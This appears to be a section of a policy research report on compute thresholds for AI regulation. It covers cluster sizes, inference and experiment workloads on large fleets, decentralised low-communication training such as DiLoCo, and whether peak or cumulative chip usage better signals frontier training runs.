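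The number of companies has grown much less than the number of sites. Twenty of the 21 sites belong to eight companies: Alibaba, Amazon, CoreWeave, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI. If the Commerce proposal had become law, its paperwork would probably still fall on fewer than 15 companies. But a report of a cluster of 101,000 H100s would no longer point to an exceptional project, because such a cluster has about 13% of the capacity that Meta's site had in May.

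Whether the line should have risen depends on its purpose. If a regulator wants to find the few projects at the frontier, the line has to keep up with the largest clusters. If the aim is to find anyone who can build a model with a particular dangerous ability, the line may have to fall as algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year. At that rate, a run in December 2026 can match one from September 2024 that used about 12 times as much compute. Scher and colleagues have the second aim, and they expect their limit might have to drop from 16 H100-equivalents to eight.

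### Lines that move

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would put unnecessary rules on relatively benign models. Lawmakers have tried several ways to keep thresholds up to date.

The simplest way to keep a threshold current is to let an agency change it. Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to update both of its thresholds regularly, but the agency's proposal ten months later kept them at 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters and 10²⁶ operations for training. SB 1047 would have had a state agency update the training threshold every year from 2027, but it had no similar process for the cluster threshold, so the gap between the two could have grown. Under the proposed treaty, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30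 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

A 2025 Senate bill would leave control of the 10²⁶ training threshold with Congress. The Secretary of Energy could propose a replacement, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would protect companies from sudden changes, but the threshold would probably become outdated because clusters are growing so quickly.

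Other thresholds move without anyone changing them. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more training, so a cost threshold rises when measured in FLOP. At Epoch AI's estimate of 1.35-fold growth a year, it doubles in about 2.3 years, far more slowly than the largest data centres grow. A threshold in megawatts corresponds to more computing power as chips become more efficient. The change from H100s to GB200s increased the computing power that fits within 50 megawatts by about 75%.

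A regulator could also set the threshold relative to the largest known cluster. A threshold at half that cluster's size would have been 380,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 and would have covered five sites instead of 21. But a cluster just below it could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in under eight days. Companies would also find it hard to plan, because a competitor's new data centre could raise the threshold while they were building. And the regulator would need reliable figures for the largest clusters, but the US government has no general rule for collecting them now that the order's reporting duties are gone.

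## What other work occupies many chips at once?

Serving a popular model can take as many chips as training it did, and so can running dozens of experiments side by side. The largest AI developers do all of this at once, on fleets of chips that they keep for years. An alarm based on peak capacity can therefore go off when no frontier training run is under way, or stay on so long that it no longer indicates when one begins.

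### How many chips serve one copy of a model

Inference software handles a request in two phases. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and store intermediate results. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time. Large services often give each phase its own group of chips, because prefill mostly needs fast arithmetic and decode needs fast memory. Each group then holds a complete copy of the model.

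The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published unusually precise figures for serving its V3 model. The model's 671 billion parameters, at one byte each, would just fit into the memory of nine H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed and slower links. But the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the smallest deployment unit as 32 GPUs for prefill and 320 for decode.

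Spreading the model across many GPUs makes decoding more efficient. During decode, a GPU spends much of its time reading parameters from memory, and one read can serve many users' tokens. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 256 experts in most layers. In a group of 320 GPUs, each GPU reads only one expert per layer and handles the tokens that need it from all the group's users.

Later groups have mostly been smaller. The other figures in the table come from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, *ExpertPlex* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), *BatchGen* (2026), *ISER-MoE* (2026) and *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026).

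| Model | Chips that work together | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 352 | 32 for prefill, 320 for decode |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, later setup | 176 | 32 for prefill, 144 for decode |
| Kimi-K2 | 128 | H200s |
| DeepSeek-R1, in a 2026 test | 16 | Up to eight separate groups |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, November 2026 | 40 to 56 | Part of one 72-GPU rack |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, November 2026 | 8 | One group |

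Even the largest of these is about 2% of the 16,384 chips that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

Operators have reasons to keep these groups of chips small. *BatchGen* describes a system that runs one copy of DeepSeek-R1 on up to 128 GPUs, but its speed rises more slowly than the number of chips because traffic between experts also grows. Wu and colleagues add that one failure can stall a whole unit, and that an operator with large units must add or remove capacity in large steps. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) presents a method for dividing GPUs between prefill and decode, mainly for groups that fit inside one rack or a similar fast network domain.

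However, larger models tend to need larger groups, since every group has to hold all of the parameters. These figures also come from open-weight models, and the largest closed models may need bigger groups. Google's 1,152-chip TPU 8i pods have room for them.

### How small groups add up to a large peak

An operator that needs to serve more users adds more groups of GPUs. In the largest test in *ISER-MoE*, a group of 56 GB300 GPUs handled 2,626 coding requests at once. At that rate, a service with a million simultaneous requests would need 381 groups, or about 21,300 GPUs. If a GB300 counts the same as a GB200, that is about 54,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the capacity of Meta's Llama cluster. But the groups don't have to exchange model data with each other, so the operator could put each one in a different building.

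Serving a model can occupy a similar number of chips to training one, as DeepSeek's own service shows. Over 24 hours at the end of February 2025, its V3 and R1 models occupied an average of 226.75 servers and a peak of 278, each with eight H800s, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (six operations for each of the 37 billion parameters that a token uses, over 14.8 trillion tokens). At 35% utilisation, the 2,224 GPUs in use at the peak could have trained V3 again in seven weeks.

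Demand for inference falls at night, while a training run uses the same number of chips around the clock. This difference may not show up in the provider's chip count. Wenxuecity (2025) reports that DeepSeek used all of these servers for inference during the day and moved some of them to research and training at night. If a cloud customer did the same, it would hold the same number of chips day and night.

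### Why inference runs on networks built for training

If inference groups are so small, an operator might be expected to save money with a cheap network. For mixture-of-experts models, at least, the links within a group have to be fast. In DeepSeek-V3, each token goes to eight experts in each of 58 layers. DeepSeek sends each expert 7,168 numbers at one byte each, and the expert's GPU returns 7,168 at two bytes each:

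8 × 7,168 × (1 + 2) bytes × 58 ≈ 10 MB per token

In the 144-GPU setup, each GPU produced 1,850 tokens per second during decode. That rate implies about 150 Gbit/s of traffic per GPU in each direction, a little of it inside the servers. The gradient exchange in the simplified version of Meta's Llama run needed only about 17 Gbit/s. A provider that looked for customers with training-grade links would find this service too. The service differs from training in that its heavy traffic stays within a group of 144 GPUs.

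Delay also matters. Google changed the layout of its TPU 8i pods because tokens in a mixture-of-experts model may have to travel between any two chips. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, data in a grid of 1,024 chips might have to cross 16 links to reach the farthest chip, and the new layout cuts that to seven.

Another reason is flexibility, since an operator whose chips all sit on one good network can move them between training and inference as demand changes, as DeepSeek did every night. Google's training chip, TPU 8t, and its inference chip, TPU 8i, also both support the whole range of AI work, so an order for either is only weak evidence of the customer's plans.

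Some inference is now moving to smaller sites. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for data centres of 20 to 30 megawatts in September 2026 because their largest projects were still under construction. If all of its power went to computing equipment, a site of this size could run about 14,000 to 21,000 H100s, so many such sites could still host a training run like Llama 3.1 405B's.

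*OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”！AI算力争夺转向20–30MW小型数据中心*, a Chinese news report by 李, cites estimates from the property firm JLL that inference made up 9% of the world's data-centre workload in 2025 and training 14%. JLL expects inference to overtake training in 2027 and to reach 37% by 2030, with training at 13%. If that is right, a large block of chips will become weaker evidence of training each year, because more of the large blocks will be serving users.

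### Many experiments on one cluster

Research can also fill a whole cluster. Before a developer commits to a large training run, its researchers test ideas on smaller models, try different combinations of data, and do trial runs to find problems early. They can do much of this in parallel.

According to Lee, Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta had enough capacity in late 2025 for 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month, or around 70 in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. If one customer ran all 70 side by side, each would use about 1.4% of the site. A provider that counted chips would see that customer occupying the whole site for three months, as it would if the customer were training one very large model.

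Lee expects another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to have capacity for more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. That is roughly 700 running at once. A 2023 frontier run could then be a routine experiment, too small to notice in the total.

Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development went to work other than final training runs, such as experiments (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Based on press reports, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. Final training runs, meaning the ones that directly produced the models OpenAI released or announced, made up an estimated 9.6% of the research and development figure, or about $480 million.

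| OpenAI's computing in 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other research and development | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The spending figures came from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. The figures also leave out the computing that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

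Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese developers that had just gone public. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. They caution that these figures measure spending, not FLOP, and that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. Spending is arguably the better measure for an alarm based on capacity, because a customer pays for all the chips it holds, including those that sit idle while someone fixes a bug.

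Final runs are a small share of spending, but they can produce a large peak. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At typical rental prices, the middle of those ranges implies a cost of roughly $400 million, which would be most of what OpenAI spent on final runs that year. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's whole fleet grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 during 2024. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate, it was near 200,000 in the middle of the year, and this run used between a fifth and a half of it.

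*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that in two clusters used to develop language models, pretraining (the long first stage of training) was only 0.9% and 3.2% of jobs but took 69.5% and 94.0% of GPU time. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports the same broad pattern for a cluster with a single developer, where most jobs are small and the large ones take most of the GPU time.

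The categories in those records differ from Epoch AI's. Pretraining jobs in the records often needed more than 100 GPUs, but such a job could be a trial run or could train a model that was never released. Epoch AI would count both as "other research and development". So most of a developer's chip time may well go to training of some kind, while only a small part goes to the run that a regulator wants to find.

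The "other" category includes full training runs for models that companies chose not to release. An unreleased model may be as capable as a released one, so flagging such a run would not be a false alarm.

### Fleets that are always large

The leading developers hold so many chips all the time that a provider cannot easily tell whether a jump in a customer's chip count marks the start of a frontier run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the estimates below, which are for the end of 2025. The last column compares each fleet with the 10²⁰ FLOP/s threshold in the old US rules, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s.

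| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Multiple of the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 17 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 16 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 12 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 10 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 6 |

These are whole fleets, spread over many sites, whereas the old threshold applied to a single cluster. OpenAI passed 101,000 chips around the end of 2023, so a trigger based on all the chips a customer holds would have activated about then and stayed on ever since, through the training of GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It would have correctly marked OpenAI as a company worth watching, but that was already clear, and it would not have shown when either training run started.

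OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts, so they stay in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI. When a training run ends, the company can use the same chips for inference or the next round of experiments. In 2025, it split its computing about evenly between R&D and inference. At Anthropic, research and training took more than half of that year's spending on computing.

An alarm could respond to increases in a company's capacity rather than its total, but fleets are growing too fast for that to help much. OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, or 13% a month if the growth was steady. At that rate, it would have been adding about 200,000 H100-equivalents a month by December, about 12 times the size of Meta's Llama cluster. Growth has continued since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is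 growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

A new run may not require new chips. GPT-6 Astra's training used more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. If they were GB200s, 100,000 of them would equal about 253,000 H100s, or 15% of the fleet OpenAI already had at the end of 2025. OpenAI could have freed that much capacity by postponing experiments, although the chips would also have to be in the right place.

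Sudden jumps in capacity can be just as ambiguous. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes this as part of a rush to secure computing while demand for Anthropic's models was growing explosively. In a provider's records, the deal would look like the start of a training run three times the size of the old reporting threshold. The capacity might have been for such a run, for serving paying users, or for both.

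A sudden jump in demand is a stronger sign of frontier training when it comes from a smaller customer. If a company that normally rents 500 chips suddenly asks for 20,000 on one network, the explanations above mostly don't apply, because it has no large service to expand and no stock of chips to rearrange.

### Recommendation systems and science

The five developers in the table had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them. Epoch AI estimates that around 16 million were working worldwide at the end of 2025, or 12 million if new chips take longer to install. The five therefore used roughly 40% to 50% of the world's working total.

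Epoch AI does not fully break down the rest, but its likely candidates include smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models, and work on images, video, biology and robotics. Recommendation systems, which choose the posts and adverts people see, also use a lot of computing. Outside estimates put their share of Meta's AI computing at about half in mid-2025. Many of these systems use the same basic design as language models, so a company that trains one on a large cluster may look much like a frontier developer.

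Scientific computing can also look like training, since a weather or physics simulation often divides one calculation among many connected chips that exchange results at every step. Huawei designed CloudMatrix384 to run simulations and data analysis on the same network as AI training and inference, so an observer could not tell from the choice of hardware which of these a customer planned to run.

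Other evidence, such as power draw, can help separate these uses. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used power draw to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, but they tested only one H200 GPU and models of 4 to 21 billion parameters. In a large cluster, each chip handles a fragment of a job and often waits for the others, which could change the pattern. Even correctly identifying every chip's type of work would not show whether 20,000 chips in training were working on one model or on 70.

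## Can a frontier model be trained on chips that are not closely connected?

A frontier model can probably be trained on chips that are not closely connected, as long as the chips form a few large groups. Developers already join several data centres for one training run over fast dedicated links. Newer methods let the groups exchange results far less often, so ordinary long-distance connections are enough. But Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the largest run of this kind over the internet, used about a thousandth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, also loosens the requirement, because most of its chips never have to exchange gradients.

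### Training with fewer exchanges

Instead of combining gradients at every step, low-communication training lets the copies of a model drift apart for a while and then brings them back together. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe how a round of it works:

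1. Every group of chips starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each group trains on its own share of the data for H steps without contacting the others. Inside a group, the chips still exchange gradients at every step.
3. Each group m subtracts its new parameters from the old ones: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The M groups average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. The software treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. Every group loads the result and starts the next round.

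The simplest version of the last step would set θ to the average of the groups' parameters. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of the change in θ from earlier rounds. In the DiLoCo experiments, this produced a much better model than averaging alone.

A group can be a single server or an entire data centre, but in DiLoCo it has to hold a complete copy of the model.

### The traffic between groups

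The simplified version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run, with 6-second steps and two bytes per number, shows how much traffic this saves. Each copy of the model has to receive about two numbers per parameter, so one exchange comes to:

2 × 405 billion × 2 bytes = 1,620 GB, or 12,960 gigabits

If the copies do this at every step, each needs an average of 12,960 ÷ 6 = 2,160 Gbit/s. If they do it every 500 steps, the average is 12,960 ÷ 3,000 = 4.3 Gbit/s. The second column of figures below assumes that the groups also compress every number they exchange from 16 bits to four.

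| Steps between exchanges | Average traffic per copy, 16-bit | Average traffic per copy, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,160 Gbit/s | 540 Gbit/s |
| 30 | 72 Gbit/s | 18 Gbit/s |
| 100 | 22 Gbit/s | 5.4 Gbit/s |
| 500 | 4.3 Gbit/s | 1.1 Gbit/s |

A data centre with many copies of the model can combine their updates locally before sending the result to the other sites. An entire site of 8,192 chips could therefore run on an average of 4.3 Gbit/s between sites. Under the 2023 executive order, machines counted as connected only above 100 Gbit/s, and the Commerce Department later proposed 300 Gbit/s.

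Average traffic understates the link speed that the original DiLoCo needs, though, because the groups send everything at once and wait for it to arrive. Over a 4.3 Gbit/s link, the chips would train for 50 minutes and then sit idle for another 50. Keeping them busy 95% of the time would require a link of about 82 Gbit/s. Charles and colleagues simulated a 405-billion-parameter model with slower steps of 26 seconds. Ordinary training needed 324 Gbit/s to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. DiLoCo with an exchange every 100 steps cut average traffic a hundredfold but reduced the required link speed only about tenfold, to 34 Gbit/s.

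### Sending updates in the background

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made three changes to get rid of the waiting. They divided the model into three-layer fragments, which the groups exchanged one at a time on a staggered schedule. They let the groups continue training while a fragment was in transit, then merged the late update into the current parameters. They also compressed the differences to four bits per number before sending them, with no measurable effect on quality.

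They tested the full method by training a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens of text, with two groups that exchanged data every 100 steps. The groups exchanged 11 terabytes, compared with 4,418 terabytes for ordinary training, and both methods produced models with the same final error. They estimated that the run would take 8.75 hours over a 1 Gbit/s link, while ordinary training would take 1,097 hours.

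This method would split Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, into 42 fragments. Douillard and colleagues advise allowing no more than five steps for an update to arrive, or 30 seconds in this example. At four bits per number, a link of about 2.6 Gbit/s could deliver each fragment in that time. This assumes the method still works with 500 steps between exchanges, a figure from the original DiLoCo experiments, which used far smaller models.

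The method depends on sending fragments of the model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with background communication but without splitting it up. Training failed after about 900 steps, and a second attempt with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper failed after about 500.

Both versions of DiLoCo still require all the groups to keep pace, so one failure can stop them all. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. A central program, running on ordinary processors, holds the shared parameters. At each step it collects one fragment of the parameters from the groups that are ready, waits briefly for any that are nearly ready, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. It then sends the updated fragment back. If a group breaks down,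 the others continue training and it can rejoin later.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes Google's largest published test of training across distant sites, in which a 12-billion-parameter model was trained in four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The run was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have been over the same distances. In a separate comparison, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for ordinary training.

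The paper also reports simulations of hardware failures with as many as 2.4 million chips. With 1.2 million simulated chips that each failed once a year on average, eight groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a single group. The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips.

### The cost in quality

Groups that train separately learn slightly different things, and averaging loses some of what each learned. Charles and colleagues measured this effect by training models of nine sizes with one to eight groups and an exchange every 30 steps. The table shows the difference in prediction error from ordinary training on the same amount of text.

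| Parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

The penalty for splitting training across groups of chips shrinks as models grow, and with two groups it disappears. But part of this improvement comes from DiLoCo's momentum step, which also helps when there is only one group. At 10 billion parameters, one group using DiLoCo did as well as two, and four groups had an error about 0.5% higher.

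Small differences in error can correspond to large differences in compute. From the same data, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a developer using eight groups instead of one would need 1.5 times as much training compute to get an equally good model. If that pattern continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much as one group. This is a long extrapolation from eight groups, and it may be too pessimistic for frontier models, since the penalty was smaller for larger models.

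The number of groups therefore matters more than the distance between them. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. Splitting them into three groups would carry a small penalty. Suppose a developer instead used 254 groups of 128, the number of chips that held one copy of Llama 3.1 405B in Meta's run. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, the run would need 2.9 times the compute and take about 265 days, which is roughly the longest run Epoch AI considers worthwhile for a frontier developer.

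### A few very large sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between two developments that people often discuss together. Large cloud companies are spreading training runs over several of their own clusters, and communities of smaller participants are jointly training models over the internet.

Some frontier models, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have already been trained across more than one data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google divided each batch of Gemini's training text among nearby data-centre buildings, then combined the resulting gradients. Nvidia has tested a similar arrangement on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 km apart.

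Electricity is the main reason to spread training across several sites. US requests for grid connections above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that even five gigawatts is hard to find in one place, but easier to find across several counties or states.

Epoch AI analysed an extreme hypothetical case in which a developer builds data centres next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. The data centres have a total of 10 gigawatts of power and about 3.7 million GPUs, and 4,800 km of fibre connects them in a ring. The developer trains a model with 72 trillion parameters for about 100 days, using 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as was used to train Grok 4.

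This plan does not use DiLoCo. The sites combine their gradients at every step, as the chips in a single cluster would, so the model loses no quality. The question is whether they can do it fast enough:

- Each batch has about 1.1 billion tokens, and the sites take 4.8 seconds to process it.
- A signal needs about 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 km of fibre.
- Links of 6 million Gbit/s between neighbouring sites can deliver the gradients in about 220 milliseconds, including that delay.

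Even if none of the exchange overlapped with the calculation, the run would take only about 5% longer. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the network at $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get one. Links between sites can fail, training across sites needs more complicated software, and companies have to get permits and find scarce electricians at each location. A future training method might also need more communication than today's. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and to join several sites for projects above ten gigawatts.

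Joining sites like these would not hide them. The smallest site in Epoch AI's plan has 300 megawatts, enough for about 110,000 GB200 GPUs. That is equivalent to about 279,000 H100s, nearly three times the cluster size at which the old US rules would have required reporting. Officials who looked at only one site would underestimate the training run, but they would still see a site large enough to investigate.

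### Many small sites

Training over the internet is much harder. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second (0.06 Gbit/s). At that speed, with ordinary data parallelism, exchanging updates alone would take 5,000 years for a model like DeepSeek-V3. Exchanging them only every 500 steps would reduce this to ten years, and then compressing each number from 32 bits to four would reduce it further to about 15 months. Developers would still have to deal with computers that differ in speed, leave without warning, or send false updates.

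*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) dealt with all of these in one run. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs could join, and a blockchain-based system paid participants for useful work. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, with an average of 17, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

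Each participant trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes. It then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 differences, at two bits each plus their positions. This compression reduced traffic by a factor of more than 146. Participants saved the differences they didn't send and added them to later rounds, so the information was delayed instead of lost. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, with no participant downloading faster than 0.5 Gbit/s or uploading faster than 0.11 Gbit/s. The GPUs were therefore busy about 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% in INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet that trained a much smaller model.

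A validator program tested a sample of the updates for cheating. Participants received a negative score if their update improved the model more on random text than on the text they were assigned, because they had probably copied someone else's work.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. It did worse on several other tests, including HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). LLaMA-2-70B was trained on nearly twice as much text, and the two teams used different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet. It does show that such a run can produce a model about as good as a 2023 model of the same size trained in a data centre.

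The table compares the compute used in the largest published experiments with Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4.

| Run | Parameters | Groups | Training compute | How many times larger Grok 4 was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues' largest | 10 billion | Up to 4 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 42,000 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 1 trillion tokens | 5 billion | 8 | 3 × 10²² FLOP | 17,000 |
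| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 8,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,000 |

Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training runs had grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years.

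Epoch AI doubts that internet training networks will reach frontier scale, mainly because the participants would have to find enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A network of that size could complete about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about half the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. The Bitcoin network, a more generous comparison, has about $30 billion of equipment, enough to pay for a gigawatt-scale AI data centre. From these cases, Epoch AI estimates that internet training networks could grow to between 30 and 3,000 times their size at the end of 2025. It considers bandwidth a smaller obstacle and thinks the existing methods could probably be combined to reach frontier scale.

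The companies with the most chips have little reason to train this way, since they can afford data centres that train models more efficiently. But a regulator may care about models well behind the frontier. A rule about large clusters would miss a network of scattered participants with eight GPUs each, and Epoch AI points out that such networks limit what any rule based on large data centres can cover.

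A third case, between these two, may matter more to cloud providers. A developer short of power might rent five sites with 20,000 H100s each and link them with a method like Decoupled DiLoCo. No single site would reach the old 10²⁰ FLOP/s threshold, but together they could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, plus any extra time needed to make up for the loss of quality. The experiments with four and eight groups suggest that the extra time would be modest, but they used models of at most 12 billion parameters, and no published run has used such a method at this scale.

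### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining a model on text, developers use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem, and a program scores each one. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

This divides the chips into two groups. One group updates the parameters and has to exchange gradients over fast links, as in pretraining. The other generates attempts, which is inference, so each copy of the model can run independently. Generation also tends to take more GPU time than the updates, because the chips spend so long reading parameters from memory.

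In the simplest arrangement, the chips that generate attempts wait for the newest parameters before each round. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they continue with an older version, often two to five updates behind, while the new one is being sent. Epoch AI describes the largest decentralised example, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, which used this method to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines took part. The ones generating attempts used four times as much compute as the ones updating the model, partly because the software discarded sets of attempts that all received the same score, which gave the model nothing to learn from. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

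The links to the generating chips can be fairly slow. Suppose the updating chips finish a new version of a 405-billion-parameter model every ten minutes. At two bytes per parameter, a site would need about 11 Gbit/s to download every version, however many chips it had, and less if it skipped some. The attempts sent back to the updating chips are mostly text and take up very little space.

A reinforcement learning stage of 10²⁶ FLOP would need the same 32,500 H100s for 90 days as any other run of that size. If generation takes four fifths of the compute, only about 6,500 of them would have to be on one fast network. The other 26,000 could be spread over dozens of sites, and to a provider they would look like an ordinary inference service. The total number of chips would probably be higher in practice, because generation uses the chips' arithmetic capacity less efficiently than training does.

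How much this matters depends on reinforcement learning's share of a frontier model's training, and there are few public figures on that share. Epoch AI noted at the end of 2025 that reinforcement learning had become more prominent over the previous year. In its study of the 10-gigawatt network, it expected much of the compute to go to generating attempts and artificial training data, and modelled pure pretraining only as the hardest case. INTELLECT-2's ratio of four to one can't be used to work out the share, because it covers only the reinforcement learning stage of a run designed for scattered machines.

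### Connected groups and total chips

These changes make the size of the largest connected group a less reliable sign of frontier training. They have much less effect on the reliability of the total number of chips a customer holds at once, because the formula for the minimum number of chips does not include the network. A developer that needs 32,500 chips to finish in 90 days still needs at least that many if it splits them among five sites. If the split lowers the quality of the model, the developer needs more chips or more time.

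A provider can't fix the connected-group measure by lowering the cutoff. For a run like Meta's, a cutoff of 10 to 20 Gbit/s per chip would identify chips that combine their gradients at every step. But if two sites of 8,192 chips exchange updates every 500 steps, each chip's share of the traffic between them is about 0.0005 Gbit/s. Almost any two machines on the internet can communicate that fast, so at that cutoff the largest connected group would be all of the customer's chips. Recording the customer's total across all regions alongside the largest group at the higher cutoff would be more useful.

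The total number of chips in use may become less steady. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper describes training a 2-billion-parameter model on four permanent groups of chips and up to 12 temporary ones, to imitate capacity that is free only at certain hours. With the temporary groups, the run took 62% as long, with no clear loss of quality. A provider that measured the sustained peak would count only the four permanent groups, a quarter of the chips in use at the busiest times.

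A developer that no longer needs one fast network can also split a training run among several cloud providers. If five providers each supplied one of the 20,000-chip sites, none of them would record a peak above 20,000 chips.

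## Does peak capacity identify dangerous training runs better than cumulative usage?

Peak capacity usually reveals a large training run sooner, but cumulative usage is better at catching slow ones. Neither shows whether a model is dangerous, because both measure only the scale of a customer's computing. A provider can learn more by combining them, using peak capacity to decide when to ask a customer questions and cumulative usage to check the answers.

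### The arguments for each measure

In 2023, Egan and Heim chose a running total because providers already bill by the chip-hour. They suggested starting with a threshold near the training compute of GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached. Providers would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reached 100% without passing the identity checks.

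They acknowledged that the provider may not know in advance who will cross the threshold, because usage adds up as the customer works. They answered that anyone who wants thousands of chips has to request them ahead of time and negotiate with a sales team, but that warning comes from the capacity requested rather than from cumulative usage.

Later that year, the same two researchers compared the measures in a comment to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* (Heim and Egan, 2023). They judged possible warning signs by sensitivity (how reliably they detect the runs of concern) and specificity (how rarely they flag anything else). A billing total is sensitive because no customer can do more computing than its chips allow. It is less specific because the customer may have divided the total among many jobs. The type of cluster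 helps with specificity because inference does not need one large connected block of chips.

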